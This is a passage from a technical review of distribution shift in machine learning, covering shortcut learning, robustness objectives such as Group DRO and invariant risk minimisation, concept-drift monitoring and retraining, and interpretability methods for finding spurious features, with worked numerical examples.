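The formula holds as long as the spurious part carries no information about y beyond what the core part carries when the model is in use. Then, for any given core part, h − h̄ is unrelated to y and averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when the square is expanded.

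Suppose the X-ray detector that recognised a hospital's metal token is used on patients whose scans otherwise look alike, half of whom have pneumonia. It puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.7 with the token and 0.3 without it. At a new hospital, half the scans show the token, regardless of disease. Always predicting the average, 0.5, would give a squared error of 0.25. Relying on the token adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. If the token were still slightly informative at the new hospital, the formula would not hold, and using the token might reduce the error. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their own experiment do not fully meet the condition.

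In that experiment, models used measurements of a mathematical function to predict which of two search algorithms would find a lower value of the function. Both algorithms only compare values with each other, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order does not affect which algorithm does better. Stretching does change some of the measurements, however. On stretched functions, R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23 for a model that used all the measurements. A model limited to measurements that stretching cannot change had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and the stretched functions.

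Doubling the training data with more ordinary functions left R² on stretched functions at 0.27 or less, whereas adding the same number of stretched functions raised it to 0.58. This supports the claim that more data of the same kind do not remove a shortcut. The extra ordinary functions did help a model that could not use the shortcut because its measurements came only from the ranks of the values. Its R² rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

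### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way often have different faults, so the objective and the data do not always determine which shortcut a model learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

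A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

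D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

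A larger network, first trained on 300 million pictures, did much better on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on pictures with altered contrast, its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points between copies, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

Reliance on a particular shortcut can vary in the same way. Copies of the language model BERT scored almost equally at judging whether sentences had similar meanings, but differed widely in how strongly they linked occupations with gender. In such cases, ordinary training fails to rule out the shortcut rather than actively favouring it. The results of a stress test on one copy may therefore not hold for another, even if the developer changes only the random seed.

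### Group DRO

The two best-known remedies change the training objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g in G of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights, G is the set of groups, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum adds the loss ℓ over those examples, each with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. If the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background, the few waterbirds on land hardly affect the average loss, but they determine the Group DRO loss whenever the model does worst on them.

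Developers must supply a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the model sees in use, so someone must already have suspected the shortcut and recorded it for each training example.

The formula also makes no difference when a network fits its training data perfectly, because the average and worst-group losses are then both near zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. In a hair-colour task under standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% whether training minimised the average loss or the worst-group loss. It was 86.7% with Group DRO and the stronger penalty.

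The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst loss over several data sources amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses. In their numerical example, any mix of the data with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 gives the unstable feature, X₂, a weight between 0.91 and 0.95, so the rule still relies on it. The bird groups avoid this problem because two of them contain only pictures where the background is misleading.

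### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues propose a different objective, invariant risk minimisation. It looks for features from which a single predictor is the best possible one in every environment, where an environment is a set of data from one place, period or other condition:

min over Φ and w of Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

Φ turns an input into features, and w turns those features into a prediction, so w∘Φ is the whole model. Rᵉ is the model's average loss in environment e, and the sum runs over the training environments. In the numerical example, suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If Φ keeps both X₁ and X₂, the best weights differ between the environments, so no single w meets the requirement. If Φ keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both.

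Checking the requirement exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1

Φ now gives the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. It is zero when slightly rescaling the predictions would not reduce that loss. The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to keeping this gradient near zero, relative to ordinary accuracy.

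Unlike Group DRO with the bird groups, this method works without anyone naming the shortcut. But developers must supply training data already divided into environments, and the strength of the spurious correlation must vary between them. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) raises the main theoretical objection, that an unstable rule can look stable when there are too few environments. Suppose two unstable features average 3 and 1 for positive examples in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another, with the signs reversed for negative examples and equal noise throughout. Their sum averages 4 for positive examples in both environments, so the same weight on the sum is best in both, and the sum meets the requirement. But a rule that uses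 the sum usually predicts the wrong class in a third environment where the averages for positive examples are −2 and −2.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, the method reliably finds the intended predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features meets the requirement and has a lower loss than the intended one, so it scores better on the objective. This holds even with unlimited data from each environment. Real images may have very many unstable features, and few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

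For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the unstable features on almost all the training data but uses them on data far from every training environment. Its penalty is close to zero, yet it does worse than guessing if the correlations reverse. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. To rule it out, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of conditions in use, and they expect that ordinary training would then do just as well.

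## The case that a fixed model goes out of date

Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation are both meant to produce, in one training run, a model that will work under new conditions. Researchers who study concept drift think this is the wrong goal for a system in long use. A model can go out of date even if it never relied on a shortcut, because features that really did determine the answer during training may later stop determining it. On this view every model eventually goes out of date, and the developer's job is to find out how long that takes and update the model when it happens.

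Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, put both remedies to the test of time. They gathered five dated datasets for six tasks, trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. With ordinary training, the scores were:

| Task | New cases from the training years | Cases from later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a US yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in a satellite picture | 58.1% | 54.1% |
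| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News category of a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

The researchers then tried twelve alternatives to ordinary training, and none was consistently better. Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation need data in groups, so they used overlapping stretches of time as the groups. On paper titles, the two methods scored 39.1% and 35.8%, well below ordinary training. On predicting deaths in hospital, they scored 3 to 4 points above ordinary training, but its scores had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs.

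### The temporal drift matrix

A single split into past and future gives one number for a process that takes years. Yao and colleagues therefore also trained models at successive dates and tested each on the next few periods. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, extend this into a full table, the temporal drift matrix. They divide the timeline into K periods, train a model on all data up to the end of period i, and test it on period j:

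Mᵢⱼ = performance on period j of the model trained through period i

Repeating this for every i and j fills K × K cells. An invented example with three years looks like this:

| Trained through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| 2022 | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| 2023 | 88% | 90% | 92% |

The diagonal cells show in-distribution accuracy, which averages 91%. The three cells to the right of the diagonal show accuracy on data from after the training period, which averages about 82%. Holzinger and Colletti call this difference of about 9 points the decay. The cells to the left of the diagonal show whether a model still performs well on older data.

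### Which models decayed fastest

Holzinger and Colletti filled such matrices for three datasets. The first contains 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, grouped by year. The second contains a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the model predicts the star rating from the text. The third contains preprints posted on arXiv from 2000 to 2025, which the model assigns to seven subjects.

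For the portraits, they trained fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks in several sizes. They also used nine pretrained encoders, networks that other developers had already trained on large picture collections. They froze these encoders and trained only a simple linear classifier on their output. Rounded results for six of the 21 models are:

| Model | Accuracy at the end of training period | Accuracy on later years | Decay in points |
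|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 |
| Large residual network (a deeper convolutional design) | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| CLIP, frozen | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| Small fully connected network | 69% | 62% | 7 |

The models that were most accurate in distribution lost accuracy fastest, and the frozen encoders lost it more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that convolutional networks pick up the small details that best separate men from women in a given era, and that these details change first as hairstyles and clothing change. They did not isolate the details, so this explanation is a conjecture.

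The convolutional network lost the most points but was still the most accurate model on later years, so it would be the best choice of the six. It also started with a larger lead over guessing, which gets 50% on this task. It lost about a third of that lead, while DINOv3 lost half of its own. Which type of model loses more also depends on the training cutoff. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 16.7.

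The reviews give the claim somewhat better support. A small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, had an average error of 0.68 in distribution and 0.80 on later reviews. The error is the squared difference between predicted and actual stars, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. A simpler network that ignores word order went from 0.76 to 0.83, so its error rose less but remained higher. When both networks trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the recurrent network's error rose from 0.79 to 1.07 and the simpler network's from 0.89 to 0.99, so the simpler network did better on later reviews.

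The pattern disappeared on the scientific papers. The families that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves all scored within a point of each other and lost about 3 points, while two of the frozen encoders lost more than twice as much. The families differ in both size and design, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

### A stale model or harder data

Decay mixes two things. Convolutional networks trained through 1978 did 5.3 points better on later portraits than on those from 1978, which can hardly mean that they improved with age. Some years are simply harder than others. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often mistake harder data for a failure to adapt, and they propose a ratio to separate the two:

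g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, and A(τ, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time τ. The ratio A(t, τ)/A(τ, τ) compares two cells in the same column of the matrix. In the invented example, the 2021 model is 78% accurate on 2023 data and the 2023 model is 92% accurate, so the ratio is 0.85 and the older model is stale. If the 2023 model had been only 80% accurate, the ratio would be 0.98, and retraining would have barely improved accuracy.

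The researchers use this ratio to compute how long a model stays usable. Models that they kept training year by year on satellite pictures stayed above a ratio of 0.6 for an average of 5.1 years. That threshold is lenient, since a model with 36% accuracy counts as usable where a fresh one would get 60%. The average is a lower bound, because four of the ten models were still above the threshold when the six-year observation period ended.

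### Setting an alarm

A developer can fill in these matrices only afterwards. While a model is in use, developers usually track its error rate and raise an alarm when it is higher than chance would explain.

Suppose a model had a 10% error rate when it went into service. The developer checks its answers in batches of 1,000 cases. Even if nothing changes, the error rate will vary from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of

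√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the baseline, it lies near 12.8%, so 129 errors in a batch set off the alarm. A model that has not changed will cross this line in about 0.2% of batches. Many systems add a warning level at two standard deviations, here 11.9%, and start saving recent cases at that point so that they have fresh data if a retraining becomes necessary.

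The alarm is good at catching large changes. If the true error rate jumps to 15%, the first full batch has about a 97% chance of setting it off. If the rate rises only to 12%, each batch has about a 20% chance, so detection takes five batches on average. Batches of 10,000 cases would lower the threshold to 10.9%, but they take ten times as long to fill.

All this assumes that someone knows the correct answers. For hospital readmission within 15 days, nobody can confirm that a patient stayed out until the 15 days have passed. For loans, the wait may be years. Suppose the model handles 1,000 cases a week, correct answers arrive after 12 weeks, and the error rate jumps from 10% to 15%. The first batch after the change takes a week to fill, and its correct answers take another 12 weeks to arrive. By the time the alarm goes off, the model has handled 13,000 cases since the change and made about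 650 extra errors.

### Monitoring the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many developers monitor them instead. For a numerical feature such as income, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest difference, across all possible values, between the share of old cases below a value and the share of new cases below it. The statistic is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when their ranges do not overlap.

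This measure can't detect pure concept drift, because the inputs stay the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, give the example of a new treatment that changes the course of a disease. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain test result used to die, and only 10% die with the new treatment. If the same kinds of patients arrive with the same results, every measure of change in the inputs stays near zero while the model's risk estimates are four times the true risk. Their software can also compare the inputs separately for each outcome, which would show the change, but this again requires knowing the outcomes.

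Input monitoring can also raise false alarms. A new scanner may change every pixel slightly without affecting the model's answers, and an alarm would then prompt needless retraining.

### Waymo on the freeway

An alarm on a model's overall error rate may not go off if the model fails only in a rare condition. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, shows how much the overall error rate can differ from the rate in a rare condition. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

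On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway service in California.

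The problem would hardly have shown in the average. Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. If one mile in every thousand led past roadworks, and the cars crashed there ten times as often as people do, that would add about 10 crashes and lower the reduction to 81%. The average may not cover freeways, since an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

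A road closure changes the correct path along a route that the cars may have driven many times. This is only partly concept drift, because cones and signs also change what the cameras record. The ban doesn't prove that a trained model was out of date, since the fault could lie in another part of the software. But the case shows why developers who rely on monitoring need separate error counts for roadworks, police stops and other unusual conditions.

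### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest way to update a model is to retrain it at fixed intervals on recent data. A short window of data keeps out obsolete cases but leaves fewer examples to learn from. The alternative is to retrain only when an alarm goes off. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared these policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The model predicted which borrowers would default. The researchers first trained it on loans from before 2010, then tested it on each of the next nine years.

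| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Year-to-year change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Update only after an alarm | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual default rate. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks borrowers. The last column is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error.

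Yearly retraining gave the best predictions. Updating the model only when an alarm was triggered gave more than half of the improvement in AUC, with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. The alarm was based on both changes in the inputs and the model's measured performance, so that a harmless change in the inputs was less likely to trigger an update.

Yearly recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate on average but less steady than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum think that each new correction fitted the peculiarities of a single year and carried them into the next. This is a mild failure of adaptation, in which the update treats noise as drift. A lender using a cut-off such as "refuse above 20% risk" then accepts different borrowers each year.

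The evidence for the alarm policy is weaker than it looks in the table. With only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges for year-to-year change overlap almost entirely. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds by comparing results over those same nine years, which a lender could not do in advance. The measure of change counts improvements as instability, and when the researchers counted only years when performance got worse, yearly retraining was the steadiest policy. Each update also used the outcomes of the previous year's loans, many of which a real lender would not yet know.

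### Loss of plasticity

Retraining a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers often continue training the existing one on new data. Yao and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite pictures from 54.1% to 44.3%. Continued training favours the most recent periods, and a network may lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

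A network that trains for a long time on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the key experiment. The researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart a new pair of ImageNet classes, such as two animals. The network kept its weights between tasks. They tested it only on the pair it had just studied, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the score.

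The network reached 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. The researchers drew the pairs for each task at random, so the later tasks were no harder. The drop came from changes in the network. Many of its units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large, which slows further learning.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught a network 100 classes of pictures, five at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, because it could build on what it had learned. By the end it was about 5 points worse. The network kept its ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a very small share of the least useful units to new random values. Retraining from scratch also avoids the problem but costs more.

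### Adaptation during use

Some methods update a model while it is in use, without waiting for correct answers. One common approach adjusts some of the model's weights to make its predictions on incoming cases more confident, by minimising their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. The approach assumes that a model that still separates the classes reasonably well needs only a small correction, for example when a camera's images have become darker, and that confident predictions are a sign that the correction has worked.

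But a more confident prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a classifier that relies on backgrounds is shown a cow on a beach and gives "camel" a probability of 0.7. The entropy of that prediction is 0.88 bits. Raising the probability to 0.99 lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. This meets the method's objective, but the answer is still wrong and is now harder to correct. In the worst case, the model gives every picture the same label with high confidence.

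Updating a model on correct answers can still go wrong if the model's own decisions determine which answers arrive. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If an update wrongly marks one group of applicants as bad risks, the lender refuses them and never learns whether they would have repaid. To catch the mistake, the lender would have to approve a few applicants at random and accept the losses.

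## The case for looking at what a model uses

Alarms and scheduled tests count mistakes, but a model that relies on a shortcut may make no extra mistakes as long as the artefact behind it is present. Interpretability researchers such as Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and Been Kim, who study how models reach their outputs, therefore want developers to examine what a model bases its decisions on.

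The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of a picture into statistics for a linear model, and the other was a neural network. They performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above other pictures. But the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and that nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

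In hindsight, the near tie on horses was a hint, because the Fisher vector classifier was far behind the network on cows (47.6% against 61.1%) and sheep (49.6% against 74.0%). But an odd score can have many harmless causes, and it gives no reason to check the corner of a photograph.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. This method fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with a single input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on x.

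Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as an all-black picture, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, i is one part of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Every point on the line from baseline to input has the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller value, and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ throughout. Multiplying each value's change from the baseline by its gradient gives an attribution of 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 3 × 0 = 0 for x₂. The attributions add up to 1, the amount F rises from baseline to input. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness.

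Another method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes. Here the output rises only at the second switch, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective, but they also argued that a short list of axioms singles out their method. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of methods.

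The axioms don't specify a baseline, and the choice affects the attributions. Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), any pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a black ink mark in a photograph of skin would get no attribution even if the model relied on it.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's share, its relevance, goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

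Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to the activation of neuron j in the next layer. For example, a pneumonia detector might give an X-ray a score of 10, with 8 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. If the hospital's metal token supplied three quarters of A's activation and half of B's, and the lungs supplied the rest, then the token gets 6 + 1 = 7 and the lungs get 2 + 1 = 3, which still adds up to 10.

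Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance maps depend on a network's internal wiring, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues object to plain gradients, which measure how the output would change rather than what produced it. They compared the two methods on a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Relevance maps highlighted the ball and later the tunnel, while gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball and missed the tunnel. This comparison favours relevance propagation, though a map that makes sense to a person can still be wrong.

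### SpRAy and the horse tag

Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links maps that resemble each other and calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the pattern of links.
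4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups. If the maps fell into four completely unconnected groups, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not.
5. Have a person inspect the groups, especially the unusual ones.

The clustering groups pictures by what the model used, because it compares the maps rather than the pictures themselves. It found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another. In the remaining two it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

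Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The classifier also recognised boats by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

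The researchers suggest that the network avoided these mistakes partly because it had first trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. That fits the case for broader data. But the network had learned another shortcut, which the researchers had introduced when they made the pictures square. They had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually produced a smooth blue area around aeroplanes, and the network used that area to recognise them. The researchers had looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only when SpRAy separated the maps that showed it into their own group. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

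This is better evidence for the interpretability view than the horse tag example, because the model looked sound both from its scores and when people inspected it manually. SpRAy still needs a person who can tell a bad group from a good one. It is a separate question whether explanation methods reliably expose artefacts that nobody suspects.

### Concept activation vectors

A saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not which feature the model used there. If it marks a skin lesion, the model may have used the colour or the outline. Some features, such as the brightness of a whole photograph, have no particular location. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) instead measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses.

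To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart from the activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For each picture x of a zebra, the method then calculates

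S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the network's score for "zebra". S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The final figure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every picture's score by a trivial amount gets a perfect 1.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They discard a concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. Another limitation is harder to fix. The user has to think of the concept, so a user who has never noticed a copyright tag won't test for one.

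### Visual concept ranking

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing up to 20,000 English words at once. The paper studies models that answer written questions about pictures, in this case whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant. A separate model similar to CLIP scores how well each word matches each picture. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the studied model's activations that best predicts those scores. The method then measures how a small step in that direction changes the log-probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over all the pictures.

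The whole procedure runs repeatedly on resampled sets of pictures. A word counts as important only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of words (0.0000025 for 20,000 words).

In OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model, "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) were among the concepts that most raised the probability of "malignant". The pictures that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink of dermatologists' biopsy marks, a shortcut already known from earlier skin-lesion models, rather than tattoos or purpura. On darker skin, at least one of the concepts mattered whether or not the prompt included worked examples, while on lighter skin they mattered only without examples. In a test on computer-generated pictures of skin without lesions, adding purple dots had an effect in exactly the cases that the concept ranking predicted.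 A model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore change with the prompt, so a check made with one prompt may not hold for another.

A second model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of "malignant" when the background was a face or scalp. The effect also appeared with generated pictures. These contained no lesions, so they show that the background shifts the output, but not how often the model would miss a real cancer. For chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

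Janizek and colleagues also tested whether their method finds what a model uses or merely what accompanies its answers. They trained models on simple drawings with two features, such as squares and circles, and labelled each drawing positive or negative. Feature A appeared in every positive drawing and no negative one. Feature B was usually a sign of a negative drawing in training, but the researchers reversed this in the drawings they used for the analysis:

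| Drawings | Positive ones with B | Negative ones with B | Correlation of B with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 90% | −0.8 |
| Analysis | 80% | 20% | about +0.6 |

In a model trained this way, B should make "positive" less likely. But the model's answers depend mostly on A, and B usually appears with A in the new drawings. A tool that only correlates features with answers will therefore report that B makes "positive" more likely. Across 60 trained models, visual concept ranking gave B the correct negative sign 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a correlation method. Both methods almost always gave A the correct sign.

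The scoring assumed that every model had learned to treat B as evidence against the label, but A alone predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have ignored B. When the analysis drawings resembled the training drawings, the correlation method tended to do slightly better. Visual concept ranking also failed on positional features, such as left versus right, which an attribution map shows easily. It needs access to a model's gradients, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Its labels also need checking, since "hair" turned out to mean scalps.

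### Ranking training examples by influence

Shortcuts come from training data, so another approach traces a prediction back to the examples behind it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The influence of example i on a prediction is

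∇L(prediction) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)

Each ∇L is the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means the model would be less confident in the prediction without that example.

The simplest case is a model that learns a single number, the average of its training values. Suppose ten values average 5, and one of them is 14. The method estimates, without retraining, that removing the 14 would lower the average by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9, to 4.1. This is close to the recalculated average, 36/9 = 4.

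The theory no longer guarantees a good estimate for large networks, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested the estimates on BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They removed the 10% of training examples with the highest estimated influence on a prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% had almost no effect.

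In one of their examples, the model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most supported this answer included a sentence paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". The pairs that most opposed it also shared many words but had the opposite label. The model had apparently relied on word overlap, a shortcut that would also lead it to wrongly accept "The manager encouraged the secretary". Scores for single words can't easily show this, because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

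The calculation took about ten minutes per prediction for only 10,000 training examples. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that the same few examples often rank highest for many different inputs, which makes them poor explanations of any one prediction.

### Shortcuts in models that others build on

Many developers now add a small classifier to a foundation model, a pretrained network such as CLIP that learned without labels for any specific task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that such a classifier can inherit a shortcut from the foundation model.

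A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and their captions, reached 88.6% accuracy averaged over the two classes. All the COVID-19 X-rays came from a mixed online collection. The X-rays without COVID-19 came partly from that collection and partly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH X-rays, but it wrongly flagged ten of the 25 COVID-free X-rays (40%) from the mixed collection.

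To find the cause, the researchers examined why PubMedCLIP treats two X-rays as similar. It turns each picture into a list of features Φₖ, and the similarity of pictures x and x′ is the sum of the products Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). A method called BiLRP uses relevance propagation to divide each feature among the pixels, then multiplies the results:

R(p, q) = Σₖ Rₚ(Φₖ(x)) × R_q(Φₖ(x′))

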